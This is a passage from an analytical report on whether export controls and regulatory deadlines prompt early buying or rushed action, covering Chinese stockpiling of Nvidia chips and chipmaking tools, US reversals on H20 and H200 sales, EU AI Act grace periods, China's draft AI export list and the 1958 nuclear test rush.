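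A reserve measured in months of current use also runs out sooner if use is growing. If Huawei held a year's supply of HBM at its current rate of production, then steadily doubled production over the year, the stock would last about nine months. If Chinese factories could not make enough processors to use the memory, the stock would last longer than a year, and the HBM control would have little effect in that time.

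Training a model does not use up the chips, so a company with 100,000 A800s still has nearly all of them two years later. A ban stops it from buying more, which becomes a problem once it needs more compute than it owns. If its needs double every year, owning twice as much as it needs today delays the shortage by a year, and owning 50% more delays it by about seven months. At that rate of growth, a moderate stockpile can cover a short gap in supply, but a long ban would require a very large one.

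Chinese companies mostly faced short gaps. Nvidia's H20 reached them within months of the 2023 ban, so their H800s did not have to last until Chinese chips caught up. But the H20 was a poor substitute for the H800 in training, which made the stored H800s especially valuable for that work. In May 2025, a month after the H20 halt and a year and a half after the H800 ban, Lau said that Tencent still had enough high-end chips to train a few more generations of models. He did not say how many of those chips dated from before the H800 ban.

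## Did warnings about chipmaking tools lead China to build capacity early?

Chinese chipmakers imported far more foreign equipment in late 2023 than a year earlier, just as Japan and the Netherlands joined the United States in restricting it. Toolmakers' executives later said their Chinese customers had bought early. But China was also building factories under plans that predated the controls, so early buying probably explains only part of the increase.

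### Why machines are a different kind of reserve

A stock of chipmaking machines, unlike a stock of AI chips, lets its owner keep making more chips. Suppose a chipmaker installs enough machines before a ban to process 20,000 wafers a month (a wafer is the silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once). After the ban, the factory can still process 240,000 wafers a year, but it can't expand.

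Chipmaking tools bought early add capacity only while someone keeps them running. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print circuit patterns on wafers. According to ASML's *Financial performance*, part of its 2025 annual report, the company's sales that year included €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrades, a quarter of the total, and €24.5 billion from new machines. These figures cover all its customers, and factories with older machines may need less servicing.

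CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a paper from about November 2024, explains that toolmakers also help customers plan factories, install machines and solve production problems. In October 2022, BIS began requiring Americans to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China, though toolmakers could still service Chinese factories that made older kinds of chip. A Chinese company can stockpile spare parts in case a later rule cuts off more servicing, but it can't do the same with visits from the toolmaker's engineers.

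### The long warning of 2023

China's tool imports fell at first after the October 2022 controls. In December it imported 4,789 machines, 35.3% fewer than a year earlier. In early 2023 news broke that Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to help the United States enforce its restrictions. Pan's *Tech war*, a South China Morning Post story from those weeks, cited two unnamed people in the supply chain who described a rush to buy. One said that a Beijing equipment maker had filled several large warehouses with materials and components, some of them not under any control. The other, who bought Japanese products for Chinese customers, said some companies were ordering more than their production plans required. Traders in second-hand machines also reported more enquiries.

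Pan acknowledged that there was little hard data yet, but the accounts describe buyers stockpiling based on guesses, because the Japanese government had not yet published its rule.

Japan's rule took effect on 23 July 2023 and the Dutch rule on 1 September. ASML's licences let it keep shipping some of the newly restricted machines until the end of the year. Chinese buyers therefore had six to eleven months from the first news of the agreement to buy equipment, much longer than buyers of Nvidia's chips had that autumn.

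Evertiq's *China's chip tool imports rise 80% ahead of US restrictions* reported that China imported $4.3 billion of tools in October 2023, up from about $2.4 billion a year earlier. The article presented the rise as clear evidence of stockpiling, but the total also included machines for making flat-panel displays, and monthly deliveries can be erratic.

China's share of ASML's revenue also rose, from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, according to an AI-generated timeline attached to Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026). Some of that increase may have come from other customers buying less, as European and American tool exports to countries other than China had been falling since the second half of 2022.

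Delivery dates are also weak evidence of when customers decided to buy. Lithography machines take many months to make, so some of those that reached China in late 2023 must have been ordered before the Japanese and Dutch governments agreed to any restrictions. If other customers' cutbacks freed up machines, ASML could have delivered old Chinese orders sooner. Order dates would show how many orders followed the news.

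### What the European Commission study found

The most careful measurement is in *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), by economists at the European Commission's research centre. The paper uses monthly exports from January 2017 to August 2024 by seven producers: the United States, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore and Malaysia. The data cover 32 product categories, including 17 for equipment and 13 for chips. The paper examines four rounds of American controls, in June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023. Only the last two covered equipment, in five categories each.

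To estimate how an American rule affected EU sales of a restricted type of machine to China, the economists make two comparisons. They compare these sales with EU sales of the same machine to other countries, because the whole world may be buying more of it. They also compare them with EU sales to China of goods that no American rule restricted, because China may be buying more chipmaking goods of every kind. They attribute any change that remains to the rule.

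American chip exports to China fell by about 21% on this measure, although the estimate is only weakly significant. American tool exports did not change significantly. Tool exports to China from the other six producers rose by 66%, or about $11.5 billion a year.

| Exporter | Change in exports of restricted types of tool to China |
|---|---|
| European Union | +139% |
| Singapore | +94% |
| Japan | +65% |
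| South Korea | no significant change |
| Malaysia | no significant change |
| United States | no significant change |
| Taiwan | −38% |

The size of the increase depends on the method. Bonnet and colleagues' main estimate was 66%, but it fell to 23% when they measured the percentage change in each continuing trade flow, which gives small flows as much weight as large ones. A stricter version of the main estimate, which allowed Chinese demand for each broader group of products to change from month to month, gave about 37%. This suggests that part of the 66% came from growing Chinese demand for this kind of machinery in general.

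The extra exports took about eight months to build up. Eight months after October 2022 is June 2023, just before the Japanese and Dutch rules took effect. This timing is consistent with both a rush to beat those rules and ordinary delays in making and delivering large machines. The rise was larger after the November 2023 controls (74%) than after those of October 2022 (28%), and the economists think fear of further Western restrictions is one reason.

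The study estimates the effect of the American rules but not the separate effects of the Japanese and Dutch ones. If Chinese companies rushed to buy Japanese machines before July 2023, the extra purchases count as an effect of the American controls. A test for unusual trade found none, but it covers only the months before the American rules, so it isn't evidence against a later rush to beat the Japanese and Dutch rules.

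### Stockpiling, new suppliers or industrial policy?

China's total imports of chipmaking tools nearly doubled in December 2023 compared with a year earlier. If Chinese companies had only switched from American to European and Japanese machines, the total would have stayed about the same. But the comparison overstates the increase because imports were weak in December 2022, when the number of machines was down 35% from a year earlier. If the value of imports fell by the same percentage, doubling would put December 2023 only about 30% above December 2021.

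American toolmakers did not lose the Chinese market either. Sales at the three largest, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, grew faster in China than in the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024, according to a CSIS paper. The paper also found that their sales to China were 1.1 times American tool exports to China in 2016, 1.5 times in 2020 and 3.1 times in 2024. American companies were shipping more of their machines from factories abroad, and trade data count those as other countries' exports. Part of Singapore's 94% increase may therefore be American machines, since KLA and Applied Materials have factories there. But exports from Malaysia, where Lam has its largest factory, did not rise significantly.

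ASML's more advanced lithography machines have no close substitute, so by the reasoning of Kim's Korean study, a threat to their supply should lead buyers to stockpile rather than switch suppliers.

Industrial policy is a stronger rival explanation. The Chinese government's main chip investment fund had allocated about $20 billion in its first phase and $28 billion in its second, which began in 2019. China's share of world chip production rose sharply in 2023 as new factories opened, and chipmakers must have planned many of these before October 2022. The study's comparisons account for a general boom in chipmaking goods, but a boom confined to the types of machine the United States restricted would look like an effect of the controls.

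The best evidence of stockpiling comes from sellers. In July 2024 the chief executives of the equipment makers ASML and ASM told investors that Chinese chipmakers would soon buy less because they were struggling to "digest" the tools and spare parts they already had. The next month, a Lam executive described "inventory stocking" by Chinese customers. CSIS infers that many machines were still waiting to be installed and concludes that buyers had bought early because they expected controls. The executives knew their customers' orders and had little reason to warn investors of falling sales unless they expected sales to fall. They did not say how many machines sat unused.

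Records of when factories ordered, received and installed each machine would distinguish between the explanations better than trade data do. Long gaps between delivery and installation would indicate stockpiling, but installed machines would be as hard to interpret as the servers that American companies imported in 2025. Customs offices record machines and their parts separately, so a faster rise in parts than in machines would suggest that buyers were preparing to do without servicing. Comparing factories' opening dates with companies' construction plans from before October 2022 would show whether any opened early.

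### Did purchases slump?

China's tool imports eased during 2024, as one would expect after early buying, and ASML expected China's share of its sales to fall to about 25% in 2025. The share was instead 33% for the year and 36% in the last quarter. ASML also said that China had bought more chipmaking equipment of all kinds than the company had expected (Global Times, 2026). The slump that toolmakers predicted in 2024 was therefore late or smaller than they thought. Chinese companies may have kept stockpiling ahead of the next round of controls, or their factories may have needed the machines.

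ASML forecast that China would account for about 20% of its sales in 2026, roughly matching China's share of its outstanding orders, according to TrendForce. ASML's total sales have grown quickly, and it now expects €44 billion to €45 billion for the year, according to Huxiu's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026). A fifth of that would be about €9 billion. In 2025 China bought about €8 billion of new machines from ASML, plus an unknown amount of servicing. If the 20% forecast proves right, China's spending may fall only a little, or not at all, even as its share of ASML's sales falls.

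Early orders in 2026 are also weaker evidence of fear of controls than they were in 2023. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that customers keep raising their forecasts of how many machines they will need, and that ASML cannot expand fast enough. ASML has begun discussing orders for 2030. A Chinese chipmaker that orders years ahead may fear a ban, and the Senate proposal to make allies match American restrictions gives it reason to, but it also has to wait for machines like every other customer.

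### How companies responded to the 2007 rule

A company that fears losing foreign tools can also develop its own or help a local supplier do so. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies this response to a rule that BIS issued in June 2007. The rule required a licence for certain civilian goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. BIS's July 2006 draft covered 77 product categories, which BIS cut to 59 after public comments.

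The dropped products make a useful comparison because BIS had considered them for the same controls. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese companies that had imported any of the 59 controlled products with companies that had imported only the dropped ones. The affected companies' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5% in value. Their imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers replaced only part of the loss.

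The affected companies then did more research:

- Their spending on research and development rose by 49%.
- Their patent applications rose by 41%. Applications related to the controlled products rose by 65%.
- Their Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods filed 361% more related patents.

The last figure represents only about 0.07 extra applications per supplier each year, from a starting point of roughly 0.02. When the economists matched affected companies with closely similar ones, the rise in patents remained statistically significant, but the rise in research spending did not. A company can also file patents without being able to make a product as good as the one it lost. The economists leave open whether the research led to lasting gains in technology or productivity, and the affected companies' sales fell by 3.4%.

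The draft gave importers almost a year's notice, and affected companies' imports of the controlled goods rose slightly before 2007. Liu and colleagues suggest that the companies may have been anticipating the controls. The data are yearly, so they cannot show whether the rise followed the draft.

Companies in the 2007 case could not fully replace what they had lost, but in 2023 Chinese chipmakers could still buy many foreign chipmaking machines. Each machine they stored reduced their immediate need for a Chinese alternative. The 2024 CSIS paper gives this as one possible reason why revenue and research spending at Chinese toolmakers grew more slowly in the years before its publication. If so, early buying may delay the development of local substitutes.

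### Did the controls speed up Chinese substitution?

Two publications from the same think tank disagree about this. The 2024 paper argues that the Chinese government had already decided to replace foreign tools. In 2015 its planners set a target that half the equipment for making certain older chips be Chinese by 2020, and called for a Chinese extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, the most advanced type, by 2030. Chinese toolmakers' research spending grew very fast before and after the controls. China also came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them, though there were no American controls on that equipment.

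CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (2026) accepts that China has long wanted to make its own chipmaking tools, but argues that public money had achieved little because Chinese chipmakers did not want to use them. Before the controls tightened, Chinese tools had about 10–15% of the market. The controls gave chipmakers a reason to buy them, and their share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, above the government's target of 30%. Chinese companies now supply 40% of the market for machines that etch circuits or deposit thin films.

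The size of the jump depends on how the share is measured. 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, a report in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, cites Chinese figures that put the share of Chinese-made tools at 35% by installation but only 23% by sales value. The 2024 paper estimated 9.6% by value for 2023 and cited another estimate of 15%. The share by value may therefore have risen by roughly 8 to 13 percentage points in about three years, which is still fast.

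Early buying can also distort the Chinese share of tool purchases. If Chinese chipmakers buy 40 foreign machines and 10 Chinese ones in one year, and 30 foreign and 10 Chinese the next, the Chinese share rises from 20% to 25% although Chinese toolmakers sold no more. ASML's strong 2025 sales suggest this effect was probably modest, but it would exaggerate any acceleration after 2023. The *Electronic Times* report also credits a worldwide shortage of tools, which would have pushed buyers towards Chinese suppliers even without controls.

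The memory maker YMTC offers the clearest evidence that warnings alone can lead a company to replace American equipment. It began doing so in 2019, with more than 800 people from YMTC and its suppliers working on it full time. No significant American controls applied to the company then, but it had seen the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, the year before, and feared the same treatment. This supports the claim that American policy increased demand for Chinese tools, but the change began before the controls of 2022, so a comparison that starts in 2022 would miss it.

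Progress has varied widely between types of machine. The 2024 paper argues that technical difficulty predicts progress better than the strictness of the controls does, and lithography fits that view. In July 2026, rumours of a Chinese breakthrough in deep-ultraviolet lithography, the generation before extreme ultraviolet, lowered the share prices of equipment makers. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that Chinese lithography companies had made no notable progress, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). He has a commercial interest in saying so, but if he is right, Chinese chipmakers still have more reason to stockpile lithography machines and parts than etching or deposition tools, which they can increasingly buy at home.

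## What happened when the United States reversed its chip rules?

Companies that buy early usually expect a rule to tighten. With two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the H200, the US government also loosened its rules, and buyers had reason to think it might change them again. These reversals could make Chinese companies wait while a chip was banned, order heavily once it was allowed, or switch to a Chinese supplier. There are signs of all three between April 2025 and November 2026, but they are hard to interpret because the Chinese government was also restricting the same chips.

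### The H20 returned, but its buyers did not

Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, so when the US government required a licence in April 2025, the company had few other buyers for it. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock and purchase commitments, nearly as much as its H20 sales that quarter. It also told investors that the lost sales would lower the next quarter's revenue by about $8 billion.

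The government reversed itself in July. Becher reports that this followed intense lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who had recently held meetings at the White House and in Beijing. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, got permission at the same time to resume selling its own chip for China, and both companies' shares rose by more than 4%.

If H20 sales had continued at their early 2025 pace, the U.S. government's 15% share would have brought in about $690 million a quarter. But Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, 15% of which is $7.5 million. Colette Kress, the company's finance chief, said large orders never arrived because of geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition. According to Becher, the Chinese government was also warning companies not to buy American chips.

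Chinese companies bought almost no H20s, although any that feared another ban and were free to stockpile should have bought all that Nvidia would ship. They may have been obeying officials, using the chips they had rushed to buy earlier that year, or waiting for something better. Nvidia's sales figures are consistent with all three explanations.

### The H200 got as far as Hong Kong

Late in 2025, after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), TSMC made the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia then had to bring them into the United States, where the government charged a 25% tariff, before sending them on to China. The US government approved ten Chinese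 buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

Few chips reached mainland China and Hong Kong after the reversal. In mid-July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which required its own approval for imports.

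AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, describes guidance that officials reportedly gave to Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others in July. The companies could apply to buy a limited number of H200s for training models, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. The government wanted them to prioritize Chinese processors for inference. This let Chinese companies import chips for the work where Chinese products were weakest, while reserving the rest of the market for Chinese chipmakers.

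ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. The US government had licensed each company to buy up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Hong Kong, the obvious place to keep them, doesn't have the electricity to run them. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 need up to 70 megawatts before cooling.

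By early November about 600,000 H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong, according to two people cited by AsiaOne. Several large internet companies had each brought about 10,000 into mainland China.

These numbers are hard to reconcile. If Kessler was right, nearly all of the 600,000 must have reached Hong Kong after mid-July. Yet Nvidia sold only $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would come to $4,000 for each H200 in storage, while a much weaker Nvidia card sells for about $11,400. Either the estimate is too high, or Nvidia had not yet recorded most of these chips as sales to China.

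It is also unclear who owns the chips. If Chinese companies do, they have built a reserve just outside the mainland and are waiting for permission to use it. If Nvidia does, they are unsold stock and could lead to another write-off.

| Period | US position | Chinese position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to July 2025 | H20 needs a licence | no known import limit | Nvidia halts sales and takes a $4.5 billion charge |
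| From July 2025 | H20 sales allowed, with 15% for the government from August | officials warn against American chips | about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter to October |
| January to July 2026 | H200 reviewed case by case, with a 25% tariff | imports need approval | "very small quantity" delivered |
| August to October 2026 | ten buyers approved | small batches admitted | $2.4 billion of sales, with large numbers of chips held in Hong Kong |
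| From November 2026 | H200 sales still allowed | large imports still blocked | Nvidia stops shipping |

### Why Nvidia stopped selling

On 17 November 2026 Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned, told analysts that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics" were changing its market.

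Nvidia may have seen no point in adding to the stockpile in Hong Kong. BIS had also announced its rule on renting chips abroad two days earlier, and the company had just lost the chief executive who had lobbied for the H200 sales. Any of these could have been decisive.

The decision cost Nvidia little. Its quarterly revenue rose from $96.2 billion to $115.8 billion, an increase about eight times as large as its licensed sales to China, which made up 2% of the total. In early 2025, the H20 alone had brought in about a tenth of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia expects $130 billion in revenue in the next quarter without any sales to China, according to Wraight (2026), in *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*.

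Nvidia had seemed unlikely to give up legal sales the way Western exporters did in Russia, but by late 2026 its other customers were buying so much that it could afford to. A buyer who plans to stockpile during the next open period also needs a seller who still wants the business.

### Did buyers hoard, wait or leave?

The biggest rush of 2026 was for the RTX PRO 5500, a graphics card for powerful office computers that Chinese companies could buy without a US licence. It is one of the strongest Nvidia products still legal to sell in China. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of them, worth over $35 billion, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Chinese orders totalled more than 6 million, while Nvidia expected to make no more than 3 million worldwide in 2027. One person said Nvidia had warned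 partners that they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they had asked for.

Those orders probably overstate how many cards the companies want. A company that needs 50,000 cards and expects to get a tenth of its order has a reason to ask for 500,000. If every buyer reasoned this way, orders for 6 million cards would reflect real demand for about 600,000. The orders also have not yet produced a stockpile, because Nvidia planned to begin commercial shipments only in early 2027.

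Fear of a new restriction may still have added to the orders. 권 (2026), in the South Korean report *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*, describes a purchase of 20,000 cards by Shenzhen-listed Tansun Technology. Tansun warned its shareholders that foreign technology rules, as well as shortages, could delay or reduce the delivery. But the report attributes the wider rush to long-running US controls and a shortage of computing power, which would make companies order more even if they expected no further change in the rules. Nobody can say how much of the buying is hoarding without figures for what companies hold and what they use.

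The same report has the best evidence that some companies waited. In 2025 Chinese companies avoided an earlier Nvidia card for the Chinese market, the RTX 6000D, because they thought it too expensive for its performance. Nvidia later stopped making it, and its price in China doubled. Buyers then rushed to order the RTX PRO 5500, which performs about as well. Waiting had looked reasonable in 2025 because the US government was allowing H20 sales again and soon promised to allow H200 sales too. But the companies that waited may get an equivalent card about a year and a half late, if at all.

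That sequence fits the theory that buyers wait when they expect rules to loosen. But buyers gave price as their reason, and 권 does not report that anyone was waiting for a better chip.

Prices suggest that traders did not expect the H200's legalisation to bring many chips into China. At the end of October 2026 sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one person cited by AsiaOne. Buyers should not have paid that much if they expected licensed chips to be plentiful soon. Rapid growth in demand could also have raised the price, and one person's quote is weak evidence about the whole market.

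There is better data on switching suppliers. The research firm IDC estimates that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000.

| Supplier | Share of accelerators shipped in China, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% |
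| Huawei | 28% |
| T-Head (owned by Alibaba) | 7% |
| Cambricon | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (owned by Baidu) | 4% |
| Hygon | 3% |

The 44% fall exaggerates how many customers left. Nvidia must have shipped about 1.2 million accelerators in the first half of 2025, and those included many H20s that companies had ordered while they feared a ban.

IDC also doesn't say which Nvidia products made up the 678,000 chips. Very few H200s had arrived by July, so the total may include weaker legal cards and perhaps chips that reached China without a licence. Huang has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to effectively nothing, so he and IDC are very unlikely to be counting the same thing.

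A count of chips also gives little information about how customers use them. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that Nvidia kept its lead in training the most advanced models even after Chinese suppliers had taken more than half of the Chinese market.

China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) lists the US restrictions, the Chinese government's promotion of local chips, and its import approvals as causes of Nvidia's decline. None of these is a reversal of US policy, and a steady American ban would also have pushed buyers towards Huawei. The orders for the RTX PRO 5500 suggest that many Chinese companies would buy more from Nvidia if they could. Korean buyers of hydrogen fluoride avoided Japanese suppliers even though Japan never refused them a shipment, whereas many of Nvidia's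 Chinese customers couldn't get the chips.

### Does trade recover when a restriction ends?

Governments lift sanctions about as often as they impose them, so sanctions offer many more cases for comparison. Kwon and colleagues found that complete trade sanctions cut trade by 58% while in force. They also followed the same pairs of countries for up to ten years after the sanctions ended, and found that trade returned to near its earlier level within about a year.

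On average, trade after the sanctions was an estimated 7% above its earlier level, but the standard error implies a range from about 30% below to 65% above. The older statistical method that most studies use would have put trade 34% above, which Kwon and colleagues think is too optimistic.

Trade recovery depended on how long the sanctions had lasted. After sanctions of six years or less, trade rose above its old level. After sanctions of seven to fourteen years, it improved a little but stayed below its old level, although the shortfall was not statistically significant. The economists suggest that a short interruption leaves buyers with unmet demand and low stocks, while a long one gives them time to find other suppliers. Agricultural trade improved only a little after sanctions, perhaps because importers had already replaced their old suppliers.

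By this measure the H200 should have sold well. The US government had restricted chips of its class for a little over three years, and Chinese companies plainly wanted them. There are several reasons why the average case is a poor guide here:

- The Chinese government did not let its companies buy freely once the American restriction eased.
- Kwon and colleagues left out the years after a government imposed complete sanctions again, so their result describes sanctions that stayed lifted. Chinese buyers had seen the US government halt the H20 and then allow it again within months.
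- They measured all trade between two countries under complete sanctions. For partial trade sanctions, which are closer to chip controls, they found no significant effect on total trade. A restriction on a few products can be severe for those products and still barely move the total.

Sanctions reduced trade most in manufactured goods with both civilian and military uses, by about 52%. Chips belong in that category, but the study gives no separate figure for how well trade in those goods recovered.

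### The case for the reversals

A restriction is useful in negotiations only if the government is willing to lift it. The US government loosened its rules on both chips during trade talks with China. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that allowing H20 sales was part of a deal under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers were short of. If so, the US government got a good bargain, because in return it allowed sales of a fairly weak chip that Chinese companies then hardly bought.

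The H200 decision also tested whether the Chinese government would let its companies depend on Nvidia again, which American officials could only guess beforehand. They learned that the companies wanted the chips and that the government would ration them. The test gave China little additional computing power. If five companies received 10,000 H200s each, the total of 50,000 would be about 2.5% of the roughly 2 million accelerators that IDC counted in China in half a year. The H200s' share of computing power would be larger, because each is more powerful than most Chinese chips, but still small.

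Nvidia argues instead that selling to China keeps Chinese developers on American technology. Huang has complained that the controls hand a $50 billion market to Huawei, and Nvidia has called the curbs "outdated" (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*). Nvidia would profit from looser rules, so its claims are weak evidence by themselves, though Huawei's rising shipments are consistent with them.

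### The case against them

The most damaging criticism is that the reversals gave the Chinese government a choice it did not have under a ban. Once H200 chips were legal to export, Chinese officials could let in a few for training, reserve other work for local chipmakers and decide about the rest later. The US government wanted either to deny China computing power or to keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers, and the reversals did neither well.

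The reversals also made the American restrictions harder to justify. The controls are officially for national security, but charging 15% or 25% on a dangerous chip doesn't make it safer. A foreign buyer who sees the government accept money for an exception may reasonably conclude that the next restriction is negotiable too, and so have a reason to wait it out.

The reversals also hurt supply. Nvidia lost $4.5 billion on chips it had designed to meet one version of the rules, which gave it good reason to shift scarce factory capacity to customers outside China. 권 expects the supply of RTX PRO 5500 cards to be limited because TSMC will be busy making Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. Chinese buyers could not safely design a data centre around a chip that either government might block before it arrived.

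Some of this criticism blames the reversals for harm that the restrictions did. Nvidia's charge came from the sudden tightening in April 2025, and a permanent ban on the H20 would have cost it just as much. Smuggling also flourishes under steady bans. Few H200s had entered the mainland by October 2026, so the reversals had done little to weaken restraint or restore trade.

The bargaining argument is stronger for the H20 than for the H200, because Lutnick named something that the United States received in return. The H200 permission has so far produced tariff revenue and one quarter of modest sales. Its largest effect may come from the chips reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, which are nearly as numerous as all the Nvidia accelerators that IDC counted in China in the first half of 2026. Nvidia's decision to stop shipping does not affect those chips, and the Chinese government could approve their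 import at any time.

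## Do developers and states rush to build capability before a limit?

Rushing to beat a rule is harder when the rule restricts capability instead of goods. A company can buy chips early if it has money and a willing seller, but it can release an AI model early only if the model is nearly finished. Similarly, a government can test a weapon early only if its laboratories have one ready. Nuclear powers have still rushed to beat such limits at least twice. There is almost no sign that AI developers have done the same, though no government has yet set a firm limit on how capable a model may be.

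### Start dates in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its requirements take effect in stages. At each stage, the Act treats products already on the market more leniently than new ones.

The EU's duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began on 2 August 2025. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data, and developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks. A model released in the EU before that date has until 2 August 2027 to comply. Most leading models probably stay in commercial use for less than two years, so a developer might retire some of them without complying.

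High-risk systems, such as software for hiring or lending, get a more generous exemption. A system on sale before the duties begin is exempt indefinitely unless its developer significantly changes the design, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Diffusion Rule's savings clause, by contrast, lasted about a month. The exemption rewards companies for releasing a product early and then leaving it alone. This is valuable to the maker of a component that sells unchanged for ten years, but a company that rebuilds its hiring software every year gains little, because the first major redesign ends the exemption.

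The Digital Omnibus, which amends the EU AI Act, has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It delayed duties for stand-alone uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also delayed duties for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

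The amendment took effect six days before the first of the old deadlines. A company that had hurried to get a system on sale by August 2026 was preparing for duties that did not take effect as scheduled, much like the buyers who rushed to get chips ahead of the Diffusion Rule. Companies running late gained sixteen months. The postponement gives developers more time to put systems on the market under the exemption and less reason to hurry, and it may lead some to expect another postponement in 2027.

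There seems to be no evidence that any developer brought a release forward to beat one of these dates. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties for general-purpose models began, so it missed the two-year grace period. Complying probably cost it little extra, because it had already agreed to follow the EU's voluntary code for such models. Competition between the leading companies also probably affects release dates far more than a documentation duty does.

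Uncertainty about European rules has more visibly caused delay than a rush to build. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would keep its upcoming image-reading models out of the EU because it found the regulation there unpredictable. Its complaint was mainly about privacy law, so this is only loose evidence about the AI Act, but holding back a product until the rules are clear is what Bernanke's theory predicts.

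### China's draft export list

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, computing clusters and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, a Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreign customers use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or research papers would be exempt.

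Under the exemption, a Chinese lab that wants foreign partners to run its model on their own servers could escape the rule by publishing the weights before the list becomes final. But publishing would also give the model to every rival, and the lab couldn't undo it. The exemption is therefore most tempting to labs that already intended to publish, and it would mostly change their timing. The draft would also simplify licensing for open-source exports, which gives even these labs less reason to hurry.

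*MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), from the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that until a final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. Companies can still export early, but officials can see which ones are hurrying. A company that will need licences from the same ministry next year may not want to stand out. BIS had no such tool during the Diffusion Rule's 120-day waiting period, although it did count shipments against the later quotas.

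Foreign users also have a reason to download Chinese weights early, while they still can. There seems to be no evidence of a rush of downloads, or of any Chinese lab publishing early because of the draft. Either would be hard to recognise, because Chinese labs were already releasing weights regularly, and downloading takes so little effort that a surge would be almost no evidence of how much people feared losing access.

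### Nuclear tests before a ban

Nuclear tests are a better place to look for a rush because other countries could detect most of them and governments negotiated the limits in public. The table gives commonly published yearly counts, though some tallies differ by a test or two.

| Year | American tests | Soviet tests | Limits on testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | none |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | informal moratorium from the start of November |
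| 1959 | 0 | 0 | moratorium |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | moratorium |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | Soviet Union resumes in September, then the United States |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | none |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | treaty signed in August allows only underground tests |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 | treaty in force |

Both countries more than doubled their testing in 1958. Most of the American tests came in two series. The first, of 35 tests in the Pacific, began in April, four months before President Eisenhower offered to suspend testing. A series that needs ships, islands and thousands of people takes a long time to prepare, so the government must have planned most of it before the offer, although a ban was already under discussion. The second, of 37 tests in Nevada, many of them very small, began on 12 September, three weeks after the offer, and ended on 30 October, the day before the proposed suspension.

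If the Nevada tests were a rush and the Pacific ones were not, the United States brought forward about half of its 1958 tests. The share may be lower, because American laboratories had tested in Nevada in most years since 1951 and would have wanted some of these results anyway. The Soviet Union behaved similarly. It announced a suspension in March, just after finishing a burst of tests, then started again in the autumn and held its last test on 3 November.

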